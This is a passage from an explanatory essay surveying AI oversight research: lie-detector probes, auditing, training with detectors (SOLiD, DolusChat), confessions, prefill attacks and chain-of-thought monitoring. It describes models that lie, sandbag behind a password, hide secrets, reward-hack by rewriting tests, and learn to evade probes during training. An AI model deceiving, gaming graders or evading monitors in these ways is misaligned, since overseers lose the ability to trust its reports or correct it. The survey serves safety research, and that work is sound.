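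In the vault, the model might output "The camera shows the diamond on its pedestal", which is true but misleading. The overseer could then add the question "Have you told me everything I would want to know about the diamond?" and fill in "Yes" as the model's answer. If the detector flags the "Yes", the overseer learns that something is missing without having to guess what. Whether such detectors are practical is an open question. Truth probes already score sentences written by researchers, but this detector would have to score a claim about the model's own conduct.

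A detector that is often wrong can still help a judge who knows how often it is wrong. It is more important that the debaters can't learn to fool it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say such a detector should be somewhat robust to attack, and that it could be useful even if it didn't inspire much confidence.

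Their plan comes close to making access to beliefs its goal. They say misalignment would be ruled out if people knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced its outputs, and always endorsed those outputs correctly. But they mainly hope to get that knowledge from AI systems that criticise one another, for example by pointing to a few flawed lines in a contract thousands of pages long.

Shah and colleagues call interpretability, the study of how models work internally, an "enabler" of their other methods. It might highlight the claims a model is least confident about, or help a debater argue that its opponent is lying. They acknowledge that such applications were not yet possible.

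### Auditing a model before release

An auditor has to decide whether to trust a model on questions nobody has asked it. Good answers in testing are weak evidence, because a model may give them only to pass the test. Shah and colleagues hope interpretability can help, because the internal process that produces deceptive behaviour should differ from the one that produces honest behaviour.

Samuel Marks, who studied truth directions with Max Tegmark, leads a team at Anthropic that aims to oversee AI systems by checking the processes behind their behaviour for anything suspicious, according to *Samuel Marks*, a profile from the AI safety training programme MATS. The work includes detecting lies that are hard to recognise from a model's inputs and outputs. The team is also interested in ways of questioning a model that don't require access to its internals, so its goal does not depend on probes.

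Suppose two programs are trained to sort biographies into nurses and professors, and in every example the nurses are women and the professors are men. One program learns to recognise the profession and the other the person's sex. They give the same answers on all the examples, so an auditor can't tell from their scores which one to trust with a male nurse. The auditor could tell by seeing that one program relies on words like "she" and "her".

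This is easier than auditing the vault's reporter, since anyone can see that a program is responding to female pronouns. If an auditor found one feature that represented "true" and another that represented "what well-informed people would call true", both would respond to nearly the same statements. Looking inside the model helps only if the auditor can tell what its features represent.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) also gave interpretability a role in checking a trained model. The company wanted to build a roughly human-level AI researcher that could work on aligning more capable systems. AI systems would help people evaluate its answers in training, and researchers would study how it generalised to tasks that nobody could supervise. To help validate the result, the company would automate the search for "problematic internals". It would also test the whole process by deliberately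 training misaligned models and confirming that its methods caught the worst kinds of misalignment.

That last test would provide the kind of known cases that evaluations of lie detectors lack. But it would not show whether misalignment that developers create on purpose resembles accidental misalignment.

Hubinger described a similar check on agents trained by reinforcement learning. It would let developers discard a bad model and start again. He thought it could quite plausibly catch a model that had learned to pursue a rough substitute for the intended goal, but he doubted it would catch one actively trying to deceive its inspectors.

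Shah and colleagues sort the uses of interpretability by how much confidence each requires. People debugging a failure or looking for ways to break a model need only good leads, which they can check by other means. Some mistakes are also acceptable in a first monitor that takes little compute. But if interpretability is a main reason for releasing a model, its conclusions have to be very reliable, and Shah and colleagues thought it was very far from that standard. They rate probing as a low-confidence technique because an ordinary probe finds a correlation and doesn't test whether the model uses what the probe reads.

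An auditor also has to convince other people. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that, to do this, evidence from a model's internals must rest at least partly on behaviour. It could be convincing if researchers could read a model's reasoning, found it malign, and showed that the malign parts predicted what the model did. A high probe score without visible misconduct probably would not convince people.

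That standard is reasonable for a company deciding whether to withdraw a profitable model. But it makes a belief reader least persuasive when the overseer needs it most, which is when the model's internal state encodes the fact that the diamond is gone and nothing in its behaviour shows it.

### Required, helpful or a backstop

| Plan | Job for a belief reader or similar tool | How much depends on it |
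|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2021 | Veto plans | Required |
| Hubinger's versions of amplification and debate, 2020 | Detect deception and give evidence to a judge | Required in some form, though a check for myopia might do |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Check the trained model | A backstop to AI-assisted grading |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Support judges, auditors and monitors | Helpful, but not yet dependable |
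| Marks's team at Anthropic | Judge a model by the process behind its answers | Central, but not limited to reading internals |

Burns's plan for GPT-n would also require a belief reader. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, proposed in 2025, is instead meant to be honest by design. An overseer with good reason to think that the design worked could rely on the system's answers, and would need a separate belief reader only as a check.

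The plans differ partly because they are meant for different systems. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however capable the AI becomes. Shah and colleagues assume that a given increase in computing power and research effort won't produce a large, sudden jump in abilities, so they can plan for the next few generations of models and defer planning for later ones. A tool that is only helpful for the next few generations might become necessary after that.

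OpenAI's plan resembles a fallback that Christiano and colleagues describe in their report. Developers would use methods such as debate to train only weaker AI systems, whose work people can still check piece by piece, and these systems would help find a lasting solution. On this view, nobody has to read the beliefs of a vastly superhuman model until the weaker systems have had time to work on the problem. The argument depends on the first automated researchers being capable enough to solve the problem and transparent enough to be trusted with it.

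### A hundred lies in 100,000 replies

Suppose a model in use gives 100,000 replies, 100 of which are lies. A detector catches 95% of the lies and wrongly flags 1% of the honest replies:

$$0.95 \times 100 = 95 \text{ lies flagged}, \qquad 0.01 \times 99{,}900 = 999 \text{ honest replies flagged}$$

Only about 9% of the 1,094 flagged replies are lies, and five other lies go unflagged. Whether this is a good result depends on what happens to the flagged replies.

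If the developer automatically blocks flagged replies, it will block nearly 1,000 honest ones to stop 95 lies, which would annoy a chatbot's users. The same 1% false-alarm rate would be acceptable in a system that performs a hundred dangerous operations a week, because it would cause only about one needless delay a week.

At five minutes each, people would need about 91 hours to review the flagged replies and more than 8,000 to review all 100,000. A second detector could reduce the work further. If it confirmed 90% of the flagged lies and 5% of the flagged honest replies, reviewers would have about 86 lies and 50 honest replies left to check. This assumes that the detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both respond to the same nervous phrasing, the second will confirm most of the first one's false alarms.

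An auditor who only counts flags would learn much less. The detector would flag about 1,000 replies if there were no lies and 1,094 if there were 100. But if its false-alarm rate on this model were 1.1%, it would flag about 1,100 replies even if none were lies. To infer the 100 lies from the count, the auditor would have to know the false-alarm rate to within less than a tenth of a percentage point, and that rate can change whenever the topic or format does.

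Reading some of the flagged replies works much better. Fifty chosen at random from the 1,094 would contain at least one lie about 99% of the time, compared with about 5% for fifty chosen at random from all 100,000. An auditor who found a lie would have a specific example to show other people, as Redwood Research's standard requires. But this works only if the auditor can confirm that a reply is a lie. The vault's overseer could not confirm this and would have to rely on the detector, expecting about ten of every eleven flags to be wrong.

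In training, each lie would have a 95% chance of a penalty and each honest reply a 1% chance. More than nine in ten penalties would fall on honest replies, but any one honest reply would still be far less likely to be penalised than a lie. The greater danger is that training makes the model's lies harder to detect. Shah and colleagues warn that an interpretability method can't be trusted for later assurance once a model has been trained against it, so a developer who uses a detector for grading may need a different one for the audit.

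### Detecting misuse is a different job

Google DeepMind's plan also describes a more ordinary use for probes, detecting attempts to misuse a model. A probe can read the model's activations as it processes a request and estimate whether the request is harmful. If the probe flags the request, the developer can end the conversation, tell the model to refuse, or hand the request to a less capable model.

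Shah and colleagues recommend combining probes with other monitors, such as language models trained as classifiers, because the methods tend to fail in somewhat different ways. They like probes for this job because probes are fast, use little compute, and are easy to retrain or make stricter. The main model has already done most of the interpretation of the text, so the probe only has to read off the result.

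*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that does more checking on more difficult requests. It starts with a linear probe and stops if the result is clear. Otherwise it adds terms based on products of activations, which can pick up combinations that a linear probe misses.

Suppose the linear probe gives a request with the activation (1.2, 0.4) a score of 1.5, or an 82% chance of being harmful. If the developer wants more checking for anything between 10% and 90%, the classifier goes on to the next term. If this term multiplies the two numbers in the activation together and gives the product a weight of 2, the new score and probability are:

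$$1.5 + 2 \times (1.2 \times 0.4) = 2.46, \qquad \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2.46}} \approx 0.92$$

The request now scores above 90%, so the classifier stops and flags it. Oldfield and colleagues tested the method on four language models with up to 30 billion parameters. For some models and some kinds of harmful request, the extra terms raised accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe.

Each request in their data is labeled harmful or harmless, and the label doesn't depend on what the monitored model believes. A recipe for nerve gas is harmful whether or not the model thinks it would work. The human simulator is also much less of a worry here, because the developer wants a probe that reports what a careful reviewer would say about a request. In the diamond case, a probe that reports what the reviewer would say may miss the theft.

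*Reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded, needs the same care. If a coding agent rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes, a person can see this by reading the changes. A probe trained on such cases may learn to detect the tampering without detecting whether the agent believes that the program works. An agent that sincerely thought the test was wrong might make the same edit. The probe could correctly flag both agents as having tampered with the test, and the developer would still not know which one was being deceptive.

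*Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* proposes a rule of thumb that applies to both jobs. When a behaviour is easy to elicit and detect, methods based on a model's internals are unlikely to do better than the best ordinary machine learning. A probe may still be the right choice for monitoring misuse because running it on every request takes so little compute. But good results in misuse monitoring are weak evidence that a probe could show an overseer something that no reviewer could see.

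## What happens when a lie detector shapes training

A lie detector does the most good if it changes what a model learns, because an honest model needs less checking afterwards. But a model can stop setting off a detector without becoming honest. Take the model that told 100 lies in 100,000 replies, and the detector that caught 95 of them. If the developer penalises flagged replies in training, the model may stop telling those 95 lies, leaving five. It may instead learn to tell lies that the detector misses, leaving all 100. The detector catches no lies in either case, so the developer can't tell from its readings which has happened.

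*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies when training with a lie detector makes a model honest and when it teaches the model to evade the detector. Cundy and Gleave, of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, call their method Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD). The method assumes that experts can recognise a lie but are expensive, while cheap labellers prefer a lie to the truth when they don't notice it.

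1. Experts label a small share of the responses as truthful or deceptive.
2. The developer trains a linear probe on the model's activations for those responses.
3. The probe scores every other response. Responses above a threshold go to an expert, and the rest go to a cheap labeller.
4. The labellers' judgments determine which response in each pair counts as better, and the developer trains the model on these preferences.

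The probe affects the model only through the labels. In the experiments a fixed rule stood in for the labellers. It gave a lie that the probe missed a reward of 2, a truthful response 1, and a lie that the probe caught −1. The chance that a lie beats the truth in a comparison is then

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1}} \approx 0.73 \text{ if the probe misses it,} \qquad \frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1}+e^{1}} \approx 0.12 \text{ if the probe catches it.}$$

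(Cundy and Gleave print 5% for a caught lie, but their rewards imply 12%, the figure in FAR.AI's later study.)

Lying therefore still pays if the probe misses it. Suppose the probe catches a share $t$ of lies, known as its hit rate, and the model can't predict which ones. The average reward for a lie is

$$-1 \times t + 2 \times (1 - t) = 2 - 3t$$

which is less than the reward for the truth whenever $t$ is above one third. On these rewards, even a poor detector should make such a model honest. If a model lies despite a better detector, it has probably learned which lies get through.

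SOLiD is attractive because it directs experts to the responses most likely to be lies. Suppose 1% of 10 million responses are lies, and a probe catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest responses. Experts would review about 179,000 flagged responses. To train the probe, they would also have to check about 300,000 responses at random to find 3,000 lies. If they instead checked 479,000 responses at random, they would catch fewer than 5% of the lies, and the average reward for lying would be 1.86, compared with −0.4 under SOLiD. Cundy and Gleave expect developers to adopt something similar to save money, whether or not it is safe.

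### Honesty or evasion

The experiments used DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 conversations that Cundy and Gleave had other language models write. In one conversation, an assistant's instructions include a log entry showing that an app recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. One of the two prepared responses describes the incident, and the other denies it. A response counts as deceptive only if something earlier in the conversation directly contradicts it.

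Most experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, trained with one of two algorithms. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), the model learns from the prepared pairs without writing responses of its own. In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), it writes eight responses to each prompt, and a reward model trained on the labelled pairs scores each response. This lets the model try many kinds of response and repeat whatever scores well.

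The training algorithm made a large difference. With GRPO, models lied in more than 85% of responses when the probe's hit rate was below roughly 70%. One model lied 93% of the time after training with a 57% hit rate, but another lied only 8% of the time with a 95% hit rate. With DPO, models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic hit rates. Llama lied 22% of the time before Cundy and Gleave trained it, so some of the trained models were more honest than the original.

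At a hit rate of 57%, lying without regard to the probe would earn an average of 0.29, compared with 1 for honesty. The model that lied 93% of the time had learned to earn more than 0.29, because almost all its responses scored below the probe's threshold. Many still scored much higher than honest ones, so a lower threshold would have caught many of these lies but raised more false alarms. The training had therefore not removed all the information the probe relied on.

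GRPO also penalises the model for drifting from a *reference model*, here an earlier version that seldom lied:

$$\text{total} = \text{reward} - \beta \times \text{drift}$$

Drift is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities for different responses have moved from the reference model's. Suppose, using invented figures, that learning to tell undetected lies raises the reward by 1 but requires a drift of 12. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is 1.2, which is more than the gain in reward. If $\beta$ is 0.05, the penalty is only 0.6, so the change is worthwhile.

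When Cundy and Gleave used a probe that caught about 70% of lies, about 90% of responses were undetected lies if the penalty $\beta$ was below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as they increased it. The penalty mattered much less when the probe caught about 90% of lies, probably because the reward model was trained on too few undetected lies to learn what they had in common.

This explanation suggests a problem for larger models, whose reward models may need fewer examples to learn what the probe misses. Cundy and Gleave simulated a stronger reward model by training one on the exact rewards. The probe then needed a hit rate of about 75% to keep models honest, up from about 60%. But the researchers found no clear trend across models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

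### Larger models

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to five Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen models with up to 32 billion. The same $\beta$ allows different amounts of drift in models of different sizes, so they adjusted $\beta$ during training to keep the drift about equal across models.

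Undetected lies became less common as models grew. When the probe caught 99% of the lies during labelling, undetected lies made up 34% of the smallest Llama model's responses and 14% of the largest one's. These figures are far above 1% partly because the final test used a stricter threshold, flagging a response only if the probe gave it a score of at least 99.9%. In the 2025 study, the probe caught only about 80% of lies at that threshold. The downward trend was reliable only when the probe caught at least 80% of lies during labelling, and the result for the largest model comes from a single training run.

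Bigger reward models were better at learning the cheap labellers' preference for undetected lies, at least when the detector's hit rate was 80% or less. The main offsetting factor was that the larger reference models were more honest to begin with, and the penalty kept the trained models close to them. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that oversight with internal probes can keep pace with models' abilities. Their results support this for the task they tested. However, some of the improvement comes from the models' honesty before reinforcement learning began, and a developer can't count on that honesty in a model that has learned to deceive.

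One of their examples involves Sarah, an activist planning a protest against a technology company. Her AI assistant has a report that her personal data has leaked to the company. When asked how the preparations are going, one trained model mentioned police patrols and counter-protesters but left out the leak. This misled by omission, like the true statement about what the vault's camera shows. The researchers classed the response as deceptive, but the probe scored it 0.0009, even lower than the 0.0043 it gave another model's response that disclosed the leak.

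The probe also has to suit the data it labels. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests at a 90% hit rate, a probe trained on DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest responses from Llama and 1.9% from Qwen. Probes trained on other datasets wrongly flagged 3.7–14% for Llama and 43–67% for Qwen. For every million honest Llama responses, needless expert reviews would rise from 3,000 to as many as 140,000. False alarms were also frequent when they trained the probe on other models' writing and used it on the model's own. Such a probe flagged more than half of honest responses from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model at high hit rates.

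A cheaper version, SOLiD-Defer, rejects every flagged response without asking an expert. A false alarm, which only wastes money in the full method, can then favor a lie. If the probe flags the truthful response in a pair and misses the lie, their rewards are −1 and 2, so the lie wins about 95% of the time, compared with 73% without the false alarm. In preliminary tests, Cundy and Gleave found signs that deception rose again at hit rates above 90%, where false alarms became common. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that SOLiD-Defer performed about as well as the full method, even when the probe wrongly flagged roughly half of honest responses. They still advise using it only when false alarms are rare, which seems wise given Cundy and Gleave's result.

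Even without the expert, the method depends on easy-to-hard generalisation to work in the SmartVault, where nobody can confirm that a flagged answer is false, because the probe learned from labels that an expert could supply. If the probe tracks what people would accept, training will reward the model for giving the human simulator's answers. DolusChat can't test this because the evidence of every lie is in the conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor that reads only the text could easily spot these lies, and that a fairer test of probes would hide the relevant information from it.

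### Rewarding a model for correcting false claims

In SOLiD, a probe helps choose the labels. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes' scores as part of the reward. The paper, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, targets hallucinations, which are false claims that a model makes up. A hallucination isn't necessarily a lie, because the model may be unsure whether the claim is true.

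They trained Gemma 3 12B, a language model from Google, on questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with access to web search, checked Gemma's claims and provided labels for four probes. One probe locates factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false. When it flags a claim, Gemma can keep it, withdraw it or correct it. The other two probes grade withdrawals and corrections, and their scores help to set the reward:

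$$\text{reward} = \text{probe score} \times \text{readability} \times \text{relevance}$$

Suppose Gemma gives the wrong birth year for a physicist and then corrects it. If the probe gives the correction an 80% chance of being good, and a copy of the original Gemma rates it 1 for readability and 0.9 for relevance, the reward is 0.72.

The grading probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the text. Training changes the model that writes the answers but not the copy, so the model can raise its score only by changing what it writes. It could still learn to write false corrections that the frozen copy represents as good ones.

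The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of every 100 false claims the original model would have made, training alone prevented 10. Corrections that the system inserted while Gemma was still writing prevented another 35 by making later mistakes less likely, and Gemma fixed or withdrew 13 more. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the original model hallucinated roughly 31% less, so much of the benefit didn't depend on training with probes. Gemma made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so the trained model was not simply saying less.

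The probes were also much cheaper than asking Gemini to grade every correction. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps and estimated that Gemini would have cost about $344,000.

Prasad and colleagues then checked whether the grading probes still worked on the trained model. For each flagged claim, the model wrote 32 candidate responses and the probes picked the best, once using activations from the frozen copy and once using activations from the trained model. The chosen responses fixed or withdrew almost the same share of errors in both cases, so training had not noticeably disturbed how the probes ranked candidates.

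This is encouraging, but the check covered one training run and compared the probes' choices only by their results. Gemini judged those results and had also supplied the probes' original labels, so the comparison would not reveal errors that Gemini consistently misses. Prasad and colleagues reviewed examples by hand to reduce this risk. The probe that flags false claims also worked on the trained model. 85% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 56% of the false claims. This is weaker evidence that probes stay accurate under training, because the model was never rewarded for affecting that probe's readings.

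Prasad and colleagues accept that more training might teach a model to evade the grading probes. Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point" in *Features as Rewards*, its summary of the research.

Another experiment gives some idea of how the probes hold up under selection. The original Gemma wrote up to 256 candidate responses for each false claim, and the success rate of the probes' choices kept rising with the number of candidates. At 256, the probes did nearly 15 percentage points better than Gemma when it graded its own responses in words. This suggests that its activations contained useful information that its written grades did not. The comparison slightly favors the probes, though, because only they were trained on Gemini's labels. The experiment also used few candidates compared with the million plans that the vault's AI might search.

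### Whether to save detectors for the audit

Many researchers would keep detectors out of training altogether. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, a post that argues for exceptions, quotes two well-known warnings. In 2022, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability "the Most Forbidden Technique" and said developers should train only on a model's final output.

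Every reward is an imperfect measure, and a model can learn to fool human raters as well as probes. The case for treating activations differently depends on what auditors can still use to check the model after training. If training on answers produces a model that misleads people, a probe might still reveal it, but Shah and colleagues warned that auditors lose that evidence if training also teaches the model to mislead the probe.

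*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026), a LessWrong post, raised this objection to Goodfire's plans to use interpretability in training. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the company's chief scientist concedes that simple ways of training against a probe teach a model to fool it. He argues that better designs, such as the frozen copy, have worked so far, and suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, whereas an auditor can use slow, thorough tools that run once before release.

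The second set of tools helps only to the extent that it catches what the first set misses. Suppose a model tells 1,000 lies, and detectors A and B each catch 900 of them. The developer trains with A, and the model stops telling the lies that A catches. If the detectors' mistakes are unrelated, B will catch about 90 of the 100 lies that remain. But if B also misses 80 of those 100, it will catch only 20. An auditor who still assumed that B catches 90% of lies would estimate that the model tells about 22, when it tells 100. Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful interpretability tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, which makes this kind of overlap more likely.

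Keeping a detector out of training doesn't guarantee that it will go on working either. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), another FAR.AI study, examined models that learned to cheat on coding tasks and reports that deception detectors can stop working during reinforcement learning even when the reward doesn't depend on them. An auditor therefore has to retest a detector on the finished model, whether or not the developer used it in training. The study also found that a strong penalty for setting off the detector, combined with a strong penalty for drift, could produce honest models. This is the main evidence that detectors can be safe to use in training on a task where cheating arises without researchers directly rewarding deception.

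Proponents of allowing lie detectors in training attach conditions. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies in relevant data, a training algorithm that explores less, a strong constraint keeping the model close to an honest reference model, and separate monitoring that plays no part in the labelling. Algorithms that explore less, such as DPO, usually produce less capable models. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes that companies run their evaluations on a version of the model from before any training on interpretability, and make that version as widely available as the new one. Auditors would then have a model whose activations no detector had shaped, but they most need to judge the honesty of the new model, since the later training could have introduced new lies.

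These conditions are workable when someone can confirm the deception by other means, as in DolusChat. The developer can measure the detector's hit rate, check whether training made the model more honest, and discard the model if it didn't. The SmartVault's overseer can't measure a hit rate on thefts that nobody can recognise, or tell an honest model from an evasive one after training. That makes the case for keeping at least one good detector out of training much stronger. The vault's AI must not use that detector to choose its plans either, because its search would favour whatever the detector misses.

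## Other ways to learn what a model knows

A second probe may miss the same things as the first, so other kinds of methods are worth considering. An auditor can question the model, read the reasoning it writes before it answers, or use a second model that describes activations in words. The first two require no access to activations, so they suit outside auditors, who have usually been able to send text to a model but not to inspect its internals.

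### Asking the model about its own answers

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, looked for a reliable way to make a model say what it believes. They tested many methods at Anthropic. The methods could learn from unrelated data but were not allowed to use labels or examples that required someone to understand the test questions, because an overseer who doesn't know the answers would face the same restriction.

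They used five kinds of dishonest model. One follows instructions written in a cipher that shifts every letter 19 places, so that "treat" becomes "mkxtm", and then denies understanding them. The model must be able to read the instructions, because it obeys new ones, but someone without the key can't tell whether the denial is honest. Another secretly tries to please reward models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. A third does worse at mathematics unless the prompt contains a password. The last two are both the ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7, which gives false answers when it plays certain roles or when a question suggests a harmful purpose.

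On average, these models were honest 27% of the time. Training them on honest replies to unrelated prompts that encourage deception raised the average to 52%. In one example, an assistant for drivers has instructions to play down dangerous faults, and it admits this when asked whether it has deceptive goals. Adding a prompt that announced an "honest-only" mode raised the average further, to 65%.

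To detect lies, the researchers showed a model a transcript of its own reply and asked whether it contained a false statement.

| Lie detector | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model | All five kinds of model, averaged | 0.82 |
| Ask a version trained to be honest | All five, averaged | 0.88 |
| Ask while pushing activations in an "honest" direction | All five, averaged | 0.54 |
| Linear probe, averaged over the whole reply | Role-played lies | 0.70 |
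| Linear probe, last word only | Role-played lies | 0.82 |

Wang and colleagues didn't give probes an equal trial. They followed Apollo's recipe, which had scored 0.96 on the same kind of role-played lies with a Llama model, and got 0.70 with Claude Haiku 3.5. After further weak results on two of the five tests, they stopped working on probes, though they caution that more development might have helped. They also found a single internal feature of Haiku 3.5 that corresponds to a correct multiple-choice answer. A detector built on that feature scored perfectly on the questions that suggested a harmful purpose, better than any other method. Some activations clearly held useful information that the general-purpose probe didn't detect.

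Asking works partly because of how researchers trained these models to lie. They trained a model to deny its secret instructions, but not to defend the denial when it later saw the transcript in another context. A model that kept its story consistent would defeat this method, and Wang and colleagues made little effort to build one. In other tests published by Anthropic, specially trained detectors in some cases barely beat simple prompting, and larger prompted models often beat the detectors.

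It is also unclear whether all the false answers were lies. When Wang and colleagues let the password model continue a conversation as the user, it called its wrong solutions wrong 77% of the time, but it also called correct solutions wrong 40% of the time. If half the solutions were wrong, about a third of its "wrong" verdicts would be mistaken. Cooney surveyed seven families of specially trained models and found, for most of them, only limited evidence that they held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. Cooney argues that this makes earlier results hard to interpret, whether a detector did well or badly.

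### Getting past a denial

A model trained to deny knowing something may still reveal it if asked in an unusual way. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One family gives advice suited to a woman or to a man but claims not to know the user's gender. Another follows coded instructions. The third plays the word game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word it must never say. A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, then tried to guess each secret.

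The best methods used only text. In a *prefill attack*, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model finish it. The auditor can also have the model write the user's next message, because the training taught only the assistant to keep the secret. These methods revealed the coded instructions and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, even when the model refused direct questions. They did much worse on Taboo. No method worked well there, though asking for the word in another language helped.

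Methods that read activations also helped the auditor, but less. One, the *logit lens*, converts activations from the middle of the network into the words the model would predict if it stopped there. Another, the *sparse autoencoder*, breaks activations down into a small number of active features that people can try to interpret. Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker results by noting that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, which leaves little trace of it in the activations. A probe would have the same difficulty, so an auditor using one should pick prompts that make the model use the information it is hiding.

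In an earlier draft of the study, the methods that read activations looked much better on Taboo. The researchers had trained the Taboo models on little besides the game, so the secret word affected the models' activations almost everywhere. When they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data, the advantage disappeared.

Prefill attacks work when only one character, the assistant, is keeping a secret. They are less promising against a human simulator, which might give the same answer in any character's voice.

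### Paying for confessions

Developers can also train a model to report its own misconduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model answers the user and then, on request, writes a separate report called a *confession*. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, says whether the answer followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A reward model grades the confession for honesty alone, and the grade has no effect on the reward for the answer.

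Suppose a coding agent earns 1 for rewriting a test so that a faulty program passes, and 0.6 for an honest attempt that only partly works. An accurate confession earns another 1 in either case. Cheating and admitting it earns 2, while the honest attempt earns 1.6. The agent has no reason to hide the cheating but still has a reason to cheat. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare rewarding confessions to an "anonymous tip line" where culprits collect a reward for reporting themselves and keep the proceeds.

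OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after an 11-word opening sentence, apparently to satisfy a grader, then confessed that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the probability that the model broke an instruction and failed to confess averaged 4.4%. If this is a share of all answers, as the wording suggests, the share of violations that go unreported is higher. For example, if half of the answers contained violations, 8.8% of those violations would go unreported.

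OpenAI also deliberately trained a model with a judge that was easy to fool. The model learned to give answers that fooled the judge, and their real accuracy fell. The same judge graded the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that describing what happened is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will convince a judge.

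This is the argument from simplicity again, and it has the same weakness, because telling the truth is easier only if the judge would notice that something is missing. When a judge knows that a test was changed, a model that lies has to explain the change. In the SmartVault, the judge sees a diamond, so the model can say "The diamond is still on its pedestal" without elaborate invention. OpenAI found that most failures to confess came from real confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. That is reassuring about today's models, but the experiment was small and doesn't show how well confessions would work for facts that no judge could discover.

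### Reading the reasoning before the answer

Many recent models write a chain of thought before they answer, and an overseer can search it for facts that the answer leaves out. The chain of thought may be incomplete, though, because training usually rewards a model for reaching the right answer and not for explaining when or how it did so.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested how early they could tell which answer a model would give to a multiple-choice question. They stopped two models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, at different points in their reasoning and used three methods:

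- a probe that read the activations so far
- *forced answering*, which made the model choose an answer immediately
- another language model that read the written reasoning and said whether it had reached an answer

An ordinary linear probe did little better than guessing, because the activation at any one word may contain no information about the answer. The researchers instead used an *attention probe*, which combines the activations from each word and learns how much weight to give each one.

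On MMLU, which mainly tests factual recall, the probe could predict a model's final answer long before the reader could. On one question about the term "New World Order", the probe was more than 90% confident of the answer from the start, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this *performative* reasoning, because the model keeps writing as if it were undecided.

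They measured it by comparing how quickly the probe and the reader became more accurate as the reasoning went on. A value near 0 means the two improved together. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, with 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond. Written reasoning therefore seems to be a better guide when a model needs it to solve the problem.

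A model may still change its answer after a confident early probe reading. On a question about Python, the probe gave 90% confidence to an answer that was right for version 2, but the model then noted that the question was about version 3 and changed its answer. Checking may also be worthwhile at 90% confidence, even if it seldom changes the result. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a sudden realisation about half as often per step when the probe's confidence stayed high throughout, which suggests that these moments often reflect real uncertainty.

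Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured an answer's timing without relying on a probe. A model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. Before each token, the researchers calculated how likely the model was to continue with each of two possible verdicts:

$$\delta = \log \Pr(\text{yes}) - \log \Pr(\text{no})$$

If "Verdict: yes" has a probability of 0.44 and "Verdict: no" has 0.06, then $\delta$ is about 2, and "yes" has 88% of the combined probability. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as settled from the first point where it led by at least this much and then stayed ahead until the model wrote it.

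In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was given simple problems, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and told to write several lines before the verdict. In the basic version, the verdict appeared after 43 tokens on average, but the model had settled on it about 17 tokens earlier. In the other versions, the average lead ranged from 17 to 31 tokens. The lead was shorter in a stricter repeat of the experiment.

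The model's preference had settled on the answer it would give, whether or not that answer was true. On one set of problems, where the model answered 84% correctly, its preference settled early on wrong answers as well as right ones. Zhang and colleagues say that their measure isn't a general measure of belief and doesn't prove the later reasoning irrelevant. The probe in *Reasoning Theater* also predicts the final answer, so it would not reveal that the answer is a lie.

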